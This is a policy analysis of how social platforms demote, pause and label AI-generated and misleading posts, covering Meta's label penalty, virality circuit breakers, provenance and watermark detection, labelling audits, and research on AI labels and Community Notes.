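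Taking away advertising revenue makes sense against slop, because many of its makers are motivated by that revenue. PPC Land cites research from December 2025 that put the income of the highest-earning AI channels in YouTube's short-video feed at more than $4 million a year. Losing advertising revenue would not bother a propagandist, or a scammer who earns money from victims. YouTube is also building systems to reduce the spread of low-quality content, according to an annual letter by its chief executive, Neal Mohan, cited in eMarketer's *YouTube juggles genAI tools and crackdown on AI slop*.

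Since October 2025, Pinterest has let users reduce the amount of AI-generated content in their feeds for categories such as beauty and home decor. This avoids much of the objection to reduced reach, because viewers decide for themselves what to see less of. But the setting still depends on Pinterest recognising which content is AI-generated.

### Meta's penalty for leaving off the label

Meta has built its rules around disclosure. When Instagram introduced an "AI creator" label in May 2026, it said the label would not affect how it distributed posts. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reported a stricter rule in August for profiles that present an AI-generated person as the one behind the account. These must now carry an "AI-generated profile" label or become "non-recommendable". People who use AI tools but appear as themselves don't need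 the label. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* reported that Meta would start looking for unlabelled profiles over the following weeks.

On 2 December 2026 Meta extended the penalty to individual posts on Instagram and Facebook. Creators must label images, video and audio that people could reasonably mistake for real recordings, though cartoons and small edits are exempt. Meta had previously required labels for realistic video and audio but not for images. If Meta detects a post without a required label, it limits the post's reach and notifies the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review to make the post eligible for recommendation again. Accounts that keep breaking the rule lose recommendations altogether (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*).

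Sunnetci (2026) reports in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* that adding a label does not itself reduce a post's visibility. This is the main difference between Meta's rule and Snapchat's, and I think it is the best feature of Meta's.

Under Meta's approach, honest creators lose nothing by disclosing that they used AI, whereas Snapchat gives them no benefit for it. Meta also only has to decide whether someone made a post with AI and whether it looks real, not whether it is true. Judging truth was the part of fact-checking that caused Meta the most political trouble.

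The weakness of this penalty is that it doesn't depend on harm. Meta stops recommending an unlabelled picture of an imaginary cottage but still recommends a labelled video of a politician taking a bribe that never happened. The rule doesn't cover a real video of an old explosion captioned as if it came from a current war. Meta's other policies still apply to labelled posts, so it can remove a labelled sexual image of a real person. But in the United States, it no longer has fact-checkers' ratings to use in demoting a labelled fake that is merely false. Limiting the harm then depends on whether viewers notice the label and take it seriously, and on whether the label remains when someone saves the video and posts it elsewhere.

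People who want to deceive will mostly leave the label off and hope to escape detection. The rule would cut their total views by roughly the share of fakes that Meta detects multiplied by the share of views that come from recommendations. If Meta caught half of the fakes immediately and recommendations supplied 80% of their views, total views would fall by 40%. If recommendations supplied only 17%, as for the large account above, total views would fall by less than 9%. Late detection would make both reductions smaller.

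### What mistakes cost honest creators

Meta has had trouble with false alarms before. In May 2024 it began putting a "Made with AI" label on posts, but the label also appeared on pictures with only minor AI edits, which surprised many of their creators. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback* describes how the company changed the wording to "AI info". That September, Meta adjusted the label again so that it would seem less like a penalty to photographers who had used an AI feature to adjust a real photo, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). A false alarm can now lose a creator most of their audience, rather than just adding an unwelcome label.

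Instagram acknowledges that its systems "may not always get this right" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). A successful review makes a post eligible for recommendation again but doesn't necessarily recover the lost views. Instagram posts have an estimated half-life of 20 hours, so a post receives 56% of its attention in the first 24 hours. If Meta wrongly restricts a post as soon as it goes up and takes a day to correct the mistake, an author who relies on recommendations for 80% of their views loses about 45% of the post's total views. The loss would be smaller if Instagram then promoted the post as though it were new.

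Adding the label may well be quicker than waiting for a review, so people who post genuine photographs have a reason to label them as AI. A false label hardly matters on a holiday picture, but on a photograph of a police shooting it would give the people responsible an excuse to dismiss the evidence. Each false label would also make the true ones less informative.

The penalty for repeat offenders adds to the risk. If Meta wrongly flagged 1% of genuine photographs, someone who posted one every day would get three or four false flags a year. Faisal (2026) reports in *Instagram Cracks Down on Unlabeled AI Content* that restricted posts remain visible to existing followers, but an account that loses eligibility loses it even for posts that needed no label. This would hurt a new photographer with few followers far more than an established one.

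The type of error depends on the detection method. Provenance data identifies files from tools that attach it, but misses files from other tools and files whose data has been stripped. A classifier can catch some of these but also flags genuine footage that looks unusual. A careful deceiver can choose a tool that leaves no trace, which an ordinary user of mainstream software probably won't think to do. Instagram has reduced this problem somewhat by warning creators before they publish if their files contain signs of AI use.

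### Whether authors find out, and whether anyone enforces the rules

Meta's December rule largely answers the complaint about shadow banning because it provides a notice, a reason and a way to appeal. LinkedIn answers it only partly. It is adding a notice to post statistics that tells authors when other members have flagged a post as slop, according to TechCentral.ie, but it won't explain exactly how those reports affect reach. Snap's announcement doesn't mention a notice or an appeal for creators whose videos Snap excludes.

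Platforms have a reason for secrecy, since a spammer who knows what triggered a penalty can avoid it next time. But a spammer with hundreds of accounts can find out anyway, by posting different versions and comparing how many people see them. Someone with one account can't do this, so secrecy probably harms honest authors more than it harms spammers.

There is little evidence on enforcement. Meta's December rule is only days old, and neither Snap nor LinkedIn has released data that outsiders could use to check its results. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce its rule well, and points to *Futurism*'s own reviews, which found that the company repeatedly failed to remove realistic AI videos of child abuse. Those failures concern removal. A platform may be more willing to limit a post's reach than to delete it, but it has to identify the video before it can do either.

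Researchers could test the rule without Meta's help. They could post harmless, realistic AI images from many similar accounts, label a random half, and compare how many views each half received from non-followers. Including genuine photographs would show how often Meta restricts those by mistake. The researchers should also strip the provenance data from some of the AI images, as someone trying to deceive people would.

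## Can platforms pause fast-spreading posts until someone has checked them?

Platforms can pause the few hundred posts a day that spread fastest until someone has checked them. But most of these posts will be harmless, so a pause is reasonable only if it ends within a few hours. In the best-known case, Facebook limited the spread of a newspaper story for about a week while it waited for a fact-check that never came.

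The law professor Ellen P. Goodman (2020), in *Digital Information Fidelity and Friction*, suggested requiring platforms to interrupt a post once it reached a certain circulation, so that people could check it against the law and the platform's rules. In August 2020 the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended "virality circuit breakers" in *Fighting Coronavirus Misinformation and Disinformation*. The same week, Goodman and Karen Kornbluh, a policy expert at the German Marshall Fund, proposed a specific threshold in *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation*.

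The New York Stock Exchange's circuit breaker halts trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A platform's breaker would trip when a post reached a certain number of views, shares or other interactions within a set time. The platform would then stop promoting the post but leave it up while a reviewer decided whether to release it, label it, demote it or remove it. On the exchange, trading resumes after the 15 minutes without anyone having to decide whether the sellers were right.

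The Center for American Progress proposed suspending only the algorithmic promotion of a fast-spreading post. People could still share it, with a notice that it was spreading rapidly and that nobody had fact-checked it yet. Goodman and Kornbluh proposed blocking the share button too, though people could still view the post. If recommendations bring in 60% of a post's new viewers, the other 40% could still arrive as before under the Center's proposal.

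### Where to set the trigger

Goodman and Kornbluh looked at the 300 most successful new posts from public Facebook pages in a 12-hour period, on several days. They set the threshold for a pause at 100,000 interactions in 12 hours, where the leading posts began to pull away from the rest. About one public-page post in 10,000 would reach it. Those posts were all among the top 300 for their 12-hour period, so fewer than 600 a day would be paused, not counting posts by ordinary users or in private groups.

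Their example was a July 2020 video that promoted the drug hydroxychloroquine as a cure for COVID-19 and got 20 million views on Facebook in 12 hours. They expected their trigger to catch it in the first few hours, but it might have taken longer. If one viewer in 20 interacted with the video and its audience doubled every hour, it would have reached 100,000 interactions after nearly nine hours, at two million views. Even then, 90% of the 20 million views would still have been to come.

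The trigger is much less effective against a fake that spreads only moderately. The illustrative table below assumes that 500 posts a day cross the highest threshold, that halving the threshold doubles the number of posts that cross it, and that each review takes half an hour.

| Trigger (interactions in 12 hours) | Posts paused per day | Reviewer hours per day | Share of its interactions that a fake heading for 200,000 gets before the pause |
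|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 5% |

A false message that one town's polling stations had closed could cause harm with a few thousand views, too few to reach even the lowest of these triggers. Goodman and Kornbluh suggested separate local triggers for such cases. They also accepted that 100,000 would often be too high, especially for posts from sites with a poor record.

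A daily average also doesn't show the busiest hours, when a breaker matters most. Suppose 50 reviewers each work a six-hour shift every day, with shifts spread evenly around the clock. Together they can clear 25 posts an hour, slightly more than the 21 that arrive on average. If a terrorist attack pushes arrivals up to 40 an hour for six hours, a backlog of 90 posts builds up, and the next post to arrive waits 3.6 hours for review.

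A harmless post could lose much of its attention during that wait. At Facebook's estimated half-life of 105 minutes, a post that depends entirely on recommendations would lose about 76% of its remaining attention in 3.6 hours, compared with 33% in one hour. A platform could limit the damage by copying the exchanges and ending every pause after an hour unless a reviewer has found a reason to extend it. Some harmful posts would then resume spreading unchecked whenever the queue was long.

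Half an hour is also optimistic if the reviewer has to determine whether a post is true. Checking a post against a list of banned content may take minutes, but Facebook's outside fact-checkers commonly took more than three days to rate a story.

### Speed alone, or speed with signs of harm

A trigger based only on how fast a post spreads can pause it without anyone judging it first, so the trigger can be content-neutral, at least until the review. Its weakness is that it would mostly pause posts that are popular for innocent reasons.

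Suppose that 20 of the 500 posts that cross the threshold each day are harmful. A breaker that responds only to speed pauses all 500, of which 480 (96%) are legitimate. Now suppose the platform adds a classifier that recognises 80% of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of the legitimate ones.

| Trigger | Harmful posts paused | Legitimate posts paused | Share of pauses that fall on legitimate posts | Reviewer hours |
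|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed alone | 20 of 20 | 480 | 96% | 250 |
| Speed and classifier | 16 of 20 | 24 | 60% | 20 |

Most paused posts are still legitimate, because legitimate posts far outnumber harmful ones. But using the classifier prevents 456 legitimate posts a day from being paused and cuts the reviewers' work by 92%, though it misses four harmful posts. With only 20 hours of work, the same team could review nearly every paused post within an hour.

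Daphne Keller, a Stanford expert on platform regulation, said in New Public's *Stopping viral toxicity before it starts* that a purely numerical cap would limit dangerous lies but also "the next Lil Nas X, or activist campaign". The harm to news could be worse, because real footage and warnings spread as fast as fakes after an earthquake, and a pause of a few hours could make a warning useless. Exempting established news organisations would help them but not witnesses who post their own footage.

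The Center for American Progress chose the combined trigger. Its breaker would respond to trending posts about the coronavirus that resembled claims fact-checkers had already rejected, that were popular in groups known for misinformation, or that came from repeat offenders. It advised platforms to test these signs on past examples first. The signs work better for recycled conspiracy theories than for a new synthetic video, which may not resemble anything fact-checkers have reviewed and may come from an account with a clean record. The 80% detection rate in the example could therefore be much too high for the fakes that matter most.

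A gentler option is to use speed to help decide which posts people review first, without pausing any. In *How We Review Content*, King and Gotimer (2020) reported that Facebook's software ranked posts for human review by how fast they were spreading, how severe the harm might be and how likely they were to break the rules. Meta lists the same three factors in its current account of how it prioritises review. This approach does not delay legitimate posts, but harmful posts keep spreading while they wait for review.

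### Facebook and the New York Post story

At 5 a.m. on 14 October 2020, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, the New York Post published a story based on files from a laptop attributed to Hunter Biden, the son of the Democratic candidate. The story alleged that he had used the family name to give foreign officials access to his father. For months, the FBI had been warning platforms to expect a Russian "hack-and-leak" operation, in which hackers steal documents and release them to damage a candidate. The warnings mentioned the Biden family and Burisma, a Ukrainian oil company.

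The House Judiciary Committee's *Election Interference* (2024) quotes Facebook's internal messages from that morning. By 8:37 a.m. employees wrote that the story was what they had expected "in the hack/leak department". At 9:06 one asked whether the FBI could tell them anything about the laptop. At 10:40, with no new information from the FBI, they were sending the story to outside fact-checkers and demoting it. Republican staff wrote the report to argue that the FBI and the platforms had suppressed the story, so its conclusions should be read with caution, but the messages give a rare view of such a decision.

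Facebook demoted the story by 50% for a week, according to the committee. Mark Zuckerberg stressed that people could still share it and remembered the demotion lasting "five or seven days", as quoted in The Independent's *Mark Zuckerberg takes a swipe at Twitter over handling of Hunter Biden*. He called the number of viewers it lost "meaningful" but gave no figure, according to a letter published by Senator Ron Johnson's office (2022).

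Twitter went further and blocked links to the story, even in private messages. It lifted the block the next day but kept the Post's account suspended until 30 October. Facebook's demotion lasted longer, about a week, perhaps partly because a demotion is harder to notice than a blocked link.

Roberts (2020), in *Facebook's new tool to stop fake news is a game changer*, described the episode as the first prominent use of Facebook's "viral content review system". Facebook had said in August that it was piloting something like a circuit breaker, according to Engadget's *Facebook is reportedly testing a 'virality circuit breaker' to stop misinformation*. But Facebook confirmed to Fox News that human moderators had made the decision. Its internal guidelines let staff manually send an important story to fact-checkers, and demote it in the meantime, if there was some outside sign that it was false.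 Although the story was spreading, Facebook seems to have paused it because it resembled what the FBI had warned about.

The fact-checkers never rated the story, and Facebook eventually lifted the demotion. The laptop was genuine. The committee says the FBI had held it since late 2019 and authenticated it long before the story appeared, and in June 2024 prosecutors used its contents as evidence at Hunter Biden's trial on gun charges. Facebook's suspicion about the laptop was therefore mistaken, though this doesn't settle whether the Post's allegations of corruption were right. Two former FBI intelligence officials now face charges of making false statements about their roles in investigating the laptop's origins, according to Scripps News' *2 ex-FBI officials charged Hunter Biden laptop investigation* (2026). Neither has yet been convicted.

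Kornbluh defended circuit breakers at the time because they limit a post's amplification without taking away anyone's right to publish it. Roberts, who thought the story was "most likely fake", worried mainly that Facebook would use the tool too rarely, since viral posts bring in advertising money. The committee concluded that the platforms had censored a true story and that the FBI's actions had influenced the election, and noted that more than 30 million Americans voted during the week of the demotion. That figure does not show how many of them missed the story because of Facebook, or would have voted differently if they had seen it. The committee also quoted a message in which Nick Clegg, then a Facebook vice-president, wrote that such decisions "could colour the way an incoming Biden administration views us". Depending on a government's goodwill could bias a company's judgment of stories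 about the people who may soon run that government.

Zuckerberg wrote to the committee's chairman in August 2024 that the story was not Russian disinformation and that Meta "shouldn't have demoted" it. He added that Meta no longer demoted posts in the United States while waiting for fact-checkers.

Much of the damage came from the lack of a deadline. Most news stories lose nearly all their attention within a week, so a pause that long penalizes the publisher even if the platform never finds anything wrong. If Facebook had been required to release the story after a few hours without a verdict, its mistake would have harmed the Post far less. The case also bears on AI-generated fakes, even though nobody used AI to make the laptop's contents. As convincing forgeries become easier to produce, genuine leaks will look more suspicious, and fact-checkers often can't authenticate a private document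 in an afternoon.

### Other pauses and emergency measures

Facebook gave Roberts one other example of a post it said the system had caught, an audio post suggesting that right-wing activists drive cars into protesters. It gave no data on how often it used the system and did not explain why the system had failed to slow four false election stories that The New York Times had identified that week, one of which had nearly three million views. New Public recounts that in August 2021 a man who threatened to set off a bomb outside the US Capitol broadcast live on Facebook for five hours before moderators stopped him. Speed of sharing may be a poor trigger for reviewing live video, because the danger can be obvious before the audience is large.

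Facebook also prepared emergency policies for the 2020 election, called "break-glass measures". According to Fox News, these required it to block certain viral, misleading claims without first consulting fact-checkers. That avoids the delay that undid the Post decision, but it gives the company more power to block posts by mistake. In an emergency, a somewhat smaller share of pauses may be mistakes, because a larger proportion of fast-spreading posts are likely to be harmful. If 100 of the 500 posts in the earlier example were harmful instead of 20, the same classifier would flag 80 of them and 20 legitimate posts, so only a fifth of the pauses would be mistakes. This is a reason to switch a breaker on for a few days around an election or a riot and then switch it off.

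Meta later had a written rule, *Posts that Indicate Suspicious Virality*, that came closer to a true circuit breaker. It allowed Meta to temporarily limit a post with "unexpectedly high distribution", especially outside the author's own country, until the author proved their identity or someone reviewed the post. "Unexpectedly" suggests a comparison with what was normal for that post or account, so a celebrity's popular posts would not necessarily trigger the rule every time. The identity check let Meta release many posts without deciding whether they were true. It was well suited to catching foreign spammers who posed as locals, but would have been a serious obstacle for a dissident who had to stay anonymous.

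Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* show that the company removed this rule, along with 13 others, in July 2025. The log gives no reason, and Meta may still use similar signals under another policy. But with this rule gone and posts no longer demoted while they wait for fact-checkers, Meta has less of a published circuit breaker in the United States than it had in 2020. Regulators may revive the idea. Ofcom, the British regulator, has proposed that platforms not recommend some posts until someone has reviewed them.

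### Provenance data as a trigger

For synthetic video of current events, a platform could pause a post when it is spreading fast and its provenance data shows it was made with AI. This would be much more precise than pausing posts based on speed alone. Reviewers would only need to decide whether viewers could mistake the video for real footage, not whether the event had happened. Often the platform might not need reviewers, because it could add an AI label and release the post automatically. Meta's December 2026 rule already works in much the same way, though without a speed threshold. Under that rule, Meta does not recommend realistic AI content until its creator labels it.

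Like Meta's rule, the trigger would miss fakes that carry no provenance data. Goodman doubted in 2020 that such marks would ever be both universal and impossible to remove. Suppose 100 videos of a riot are spreading fast and ten of them are synthetic. If five of the ten come from tools that attach provenance data, and the data survives copying and editing in three of those, the trigger catches three fakes, misses the other seven, and delays none of the genuine videos.

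A platform could instead pause every fast-spreading video that lacks signed data from a camera. If a tenth of the 90 genuine videos carry such data, this rule would pause all ten fakes but also 81 genuine videos, so 89% of its pauses would be mistakes. Until most phones sign their footage and most apps preserve the signature, a missing signature is very weak evidence that a video is fake.

Signed camera data is probably more useful for ending a pause than for starting one. A reviewer with 40 videos queued could check that the date and place in the signed ones matched their captions, release those almost immediately, and spend the time on the rest. People with older phones and witnesses who removed the data to protect themselves would wait longer, which is another reason for every pause to have a time limit.

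## Do AI labels and crowd-written notes reduce sharing?

Crowd-written notes cut reposts by almost half once they appear, but many false posts never get a note, and the rest often get one many hours late. AI labels can appear as soon as a post goes up. They make people somewhat less likely to believe a misleading picture, but they seem to reduce sharing only slightly, and platforms still fail to label many of the posts they should.

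### How a platform learns that a file is AI-generated

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found in *Drowning in AI Slop* that creators had added about 40% of the AI labels in a sample of Instagram and TikTok posts from August 2026. The platforms had added the rest automatically.

Many AI tools help platforms identify AI-generated content by attaching signed metadata under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The tool records how it made the file, computes a digital fingerprint of the content, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check which company signed the record and whether the content has changed since. But the record is stored alongside the picture, so someone can delete it without changing how the picture looks.

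A watermark is harder to lose than metadata because it is part of the picture. Google DeepMind's SynthID changes an image in ways that people can't see but software can detect. OpenAI says watermarks may survive some edits that remove metadata, but usually carry less information about where a file came from.

If a file has neither, the platform needs a detector, a classifier that looks for traces of AI generation in the content itself. YouTube introduced one in May 2026. Creators can remove a label that rests only on this detector, but not one based on more reliable signals. This is a sensible way to handle false alarms, but it also lets anyone who wants to deceive remove the detector's label. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *YouTube labels AI-generated music* that YouTube began using its own detection tools to label AI-generated music too in October.

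### Following one picture from ChatGPT to a feed

In September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ChatGPT to make a realistic picture of a person walking down a street and posted it on Instagram, TikTok and X. The file had C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark. When OpenAI announced the watermark in May, it noted that uploads, resizing, format changes and screenshots can destroy metadata.

The metadata can therefore disappear before anyone posts the file. The Decoder found that the download button in Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept the metadata, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a copy without it.

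Labelling can also fail at upload. Instagram and X labelled the ChatGPT picture within 24 hours. TikTok did not, even though the picture's C2PA metadata was intact and TikTok lists such metadata among its detection methods.

Platforms then strip most provenance data from the copy they show to users. In an earlier test, archived in the AI Incident Database, Washington Post reporters posted one Sora video to eight platforms. None kept the C2PA data, and only YouTube showed any sign that the video was synthetic. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts and found that the watermarks had generally survived but most other signals were gone. Only TikTok consistently attached a record of its own label to the file.

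Someone who saves a labelled picture from X and posts it elsewhere is therefore probably uploading a file with no C2PA record. The watermark helps only if the next platform checks for it. Viewers can't easily check for themselves. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, looked for the public detection tools that new laws require AI companies to provide. Seven providers appeared to have none, and only one of the available tools recognised every image its own company had generated.

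Viewers may not notice an AI label even when a post has one. Only 60% of Instagram's labels and 82% of YouTube's were visible on the post itself. The others appeared only in the description, which people have to open.

### How many AI-generated posts get a label

Audits show that labelling has improved since 2025, but very unevenly. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%). In 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 files made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rijsbosch and colleagues used 17 files from ten tools and found labels on 36 of their 59 uploads (61%).

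| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's 2026 audit | Labelled in Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |

The large difference for Instagram probably has several causes. Indicator found that results depended on the AI tool and the device used for the upload, and Meta's own generator didn't seem to attach C2PA metadata. Instagram may also have improved between the two audits. Rijsbosch and colleagues made only 17 uploads there, so their 82% is not very precise.

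In the test, whether a file got a label depended heavily on the tool that made it. All four platforms labelled everything from Google's Gemini. Files from Kling, a video and image generator, got a label in only one of seven uploads, although they contained machine-readable metadata and a visible watermark. Someone who wants to avoid a label can find out by trial and error which tools' files tend to go unlabelled.

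These tests measure how platforms treat files whose makers haven't tried to hide anything, so they give a fairly optimistic picture. Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the four platforms for sensitive topics such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and examined 400 of the resulting posts by hand. They found 43 deepfakes, defined as realistic synthetic media that could pass as authentic, and only 14 (33%) had a label. With so few deepfakes, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 47%. It could be lower still, because the researchers counted only fakes they could recognise and probably missed the most convincing ones.

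Some widely viewed posts also lacked labels. The median deepfake in the full sample, which also included posts found through AI-related search terms, had 160,000 views.

### "AI-generated" and "misleading" are different warnings

The label "AI-generated" describes how a picture was made, and it fits a harmless cartoon as well as a fabricated picture of a war crime. A label such as "misleading" or "false" is a warning about the claim. A platform can often apply an AI label automatically, but it has to judge a claim before warning people about it.

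In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. The experiments ran in October and December 2023, when far fewer people were familiar with AI-generated images. Each participant saw one social media post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. The researchers randomly assigned whether the post had a label, and which one. Participants said how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed its main claims.

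The October experiment had 3,223 participants and compared an unlabelled post with posts labelled "AI-Generated", "Artificial", "Manipulated" or "False". The December experiment had 4,356 participants in six groups. Its labels described the picture as AI-generated, described it as edited or digitally altered, or didn't say how it was made. Each of these three versions appeared with and without a warning that the picture "could mislead people". The group shown neither a description nor a warning saw an unlabelled post.

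Every label reduced belief. The table gives some of the results in standard deviations, which measure how much answers vary from person to person.

| Experiment | Label | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | "AI-Generated" | −0.14 |
| October 2023 | "False" | −0.23 |
| October 2023 | "Manipulated" | −0.27 |
| December 2023 | Altered, and could mislead people | −0.28 |
| December 2023 | AI-generated, and could mislead people | −0.34 |

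These effects are modest. If belief followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.14 standard deviations would move a typical participant from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and a fall of 0.34 to about its 37th. Many people who saw a label therefore still believed the claim.

The AI label had even less effect on sharing. Participants' stated likelihood of sharing the post fell by 0.04 in October and 0.07 in December, and neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero. The average reduction across all the October labels was 0.15. If the groups were equal in size, the three labels that didn't mention AI reduced it by about 0.19 on average, nearly five times as much as the AI label. The difference was smaller in December.

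The AI label may still have a small effect, since the margin of error in October included a fall of up to 0.15. Participants also saw only one post and only said what they would do. Some said in their comments that they had missed the label at first, which would happen more often in a busy feed.

People often share posts because they are interesting, whether or not they are true, so an AI label may give them little reason to stop. Consistent with this, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* found in a 2025 experiment that arguments for new policies were about as persuasive when participants knew that AI had written them. This finding may not apply to photographs, because an argument can be good no matter who wrote it, but a photograph is evidence only if someone actually took it.

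### What happens to real engagement

Data from TikTok suggest that AI labels slightly reduce engagement. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) studied posts on the platform after it began requiring disclosure. They used 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Posts that disclosed the use of AI got about 7% to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall than comparable posts, according to Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?*

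If reshares also fell by 7%, a post with a reproduction number of 0.9 would reach about 6.1 viewers for each initial viewer, instead of 10. The effect on TikTok is probably much smaller, because most viewers there come from recommendations.

Carney and colleagues also ran eight experiments to find out why engagement fell. The main reason was that people felt less personal connection with the creator, partly because they assumed the creator had made less effort. Dislike of AI and lower perceived quality were not the main reason. Disclosures that indicated more effort reduced the loss. These findings make AI labels less promising as a way to limit deception. Followers who feel attached to a travel vlogger may lose interest when they learn that AI made a video, but people rarely feel attached to an anonymous account that posts fake war footage.

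Two smaller experiments had similar results. In *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026) showed Instagram profiles to 325 people in one and 371 in the other. Participants were less willing to like or share posts with an AI label, and Sørensen, writing for Copenhagen Business School, reports that the effect was strongest for emotional posts. However, in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), the research group AI Forensics found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok, though a difference of 7% is easy to miss without a very large sample.

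Even a 7% loss gives creators a reason not to disclose AI use. Meta penalises unlabelled posts by taking away recommendations, which is a much larger loss for most accounts, so the penalty should outweigh that incentive wherever Meta can detect the omission.

### Do labels make other posts more or less believable?

People who get used to seeing AI labels may assume that a picture without one is real. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect, and it matters because many fakes have no label.

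In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested whether labelling some AI images makes unlabelled images seem more authentic. Each of 877 German Instagram users saw 12 posts, half with AI-generated or AI-altered images and half with real news photographs, and judged whether the events shown had happened. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six AI images, which read "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations and increased that of unlabelled images by about 0.05.

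Unlabelled fakes become only slightly more believable, but this applies to every fake the platform misses. If the effects stay the same whatever proportion of fakes have labels, labelling more than one fake in six makes fakes less believable on average. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 33% of deepfakes on sensitive topics had labels. At that rate, average believability would fall by about 0.05, compared with 0.27 if every fake had a label. Partial labelling therefore probably does some good overall, but the unlabelled fakes it helps could easily be the more harmful ones, since their makers may have removed the provenance data on purpose. The participants were mostly young and well educated, and other people may react differently.

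AI labels can also mislead people about images made without AI. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues found in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) that labelling AI images made people more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. For example, people would be more likely to believe a false caption on an old photograph of a real explosion, because the photograph correctly has no AI label.

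The same experiment confirmed that people became more sceptical of true claims when the accompanying picture had an AI label. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes this opposite problem as overreliance on labels. Wittenberg and colleagues cite work by Altay and Gilardi, who found a similar effect for text. Readers rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate, and were less likely to share them, whether or not they were true. Readers assumed that AI had made up the whole story. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found, in a representative sample of British adults, that an AI label made people rate an article as less accurate but had few wider effects.

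A charity that illustrates a true report with a synthetic picture to protect a victim's identity would therefore lose some credibility. A more precise label could reduce that loss, for example by saying that the picture is an illustration and linking to the evidence for the report. But software that only detects AI use can't write such a label, because doing so requires knowing what the post claims and whether the claim is true.

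### How a crowd-written note gets published

X publishes a volunteer's note only if other volunteers who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. It estimates this with a model that predicts each rating roughly as

rating = m + u + n + (f × g)

where m is the average of all ratings, u is how generous the rater usually is, and n is how helpful the note is. The rater's viewpoint is f, and g is how strongly the note appeals to that viewpoint. If only left-leaning raters like a note, f × g accounts for their high ratings and n stays low. If people on both sides like it, the model has to raise n, and X shows the note once n passes a threshold. The model also keeps n close to zero until a note has enough ratings, in practice about ten.

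This procedure makes it hard for one political side to control the notes, but it also means that X doesn't publish most of them. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes at X's parent company, report that only 10.4% of human-written notes earned the "helpful" status needed for publication. That figure covers only notes that had at least ten ratings or had already received a verdict.

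Many of the rejected notes are presumably poor, but some good ones also go unpublished. In *The trust-consensus paradox*, de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025), of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, examined the 25 proposed notes with the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and in line with X's standards, but X had published only two. Published notes can also disappear. After an influencer asked more than 100,000 followers to vote against a note on a false claim about Hurricane Milton, many negative ratings arrived within an hour and the note disappeared.

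### What a note does to reposts and likes

Slaughter and colleagues estimated the effect in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (*PNAS*, 2025). Notes tend to appear on posts that are already popular, so simply comparing posts with and without notes would be misleading. The researchers instead built a "synthetic control" for each post with a published note by averaging the engagement histories of other posts for which someone had proposed a note. The estimated effect is the difference in engagement between the post and its synthetic control after the note appeared.

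After a note appeared, reposts fell by 46% and likes by about 44%. These drops are far larger than any AI label has produced, probably because a note explains what is wrong with a specific claim. *PNAS* published a correction to the paper in March 2026, but Miller and colleagues still cited the 46% figure that September. They also cited Chuai and colleagues, who put the average reduction in spread at 62%.

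Over a post's whole life, however, reposts fell by only about 12%. Dividing 12 by 46 gives about a quarter, which suggests that about three quarters of the reposts came before the note appeared.

Notes also lead some authors to delete their posts without X ordering them to. A study of 264,600 posts, described by the University of Rochester, compared posts whose notes scored just above X's threshold for public display with posts whose notes scored just below it. These posts should be very similar, apart from whether the public could see the note. Authors were 32% more likely to delete a post if its note was public.

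### Most notes arrive late or never

Between March 2024 and March 2025, the median delay between a misleading post and its published note was 15.6 hours, according to de la Fuente and colleagues. An earlier study they cite found 14.3 hours for 2023. A typical tweet gets half of its views within about an hour and a half, so most of its audience will have seen it before the note appears.

Crowd-written notes perform worse during crises. After Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, de la Fuente and colleagues collected 50 popular posts with false or harmful claims about the storms, which together had more than 111 million views. Only 10% had a published note, and the median delay was 46 hours. After the attempted assassination of Donald Trump that July, just over 20% of 50 popular posts with false claims about the gunman's identity had a published note.

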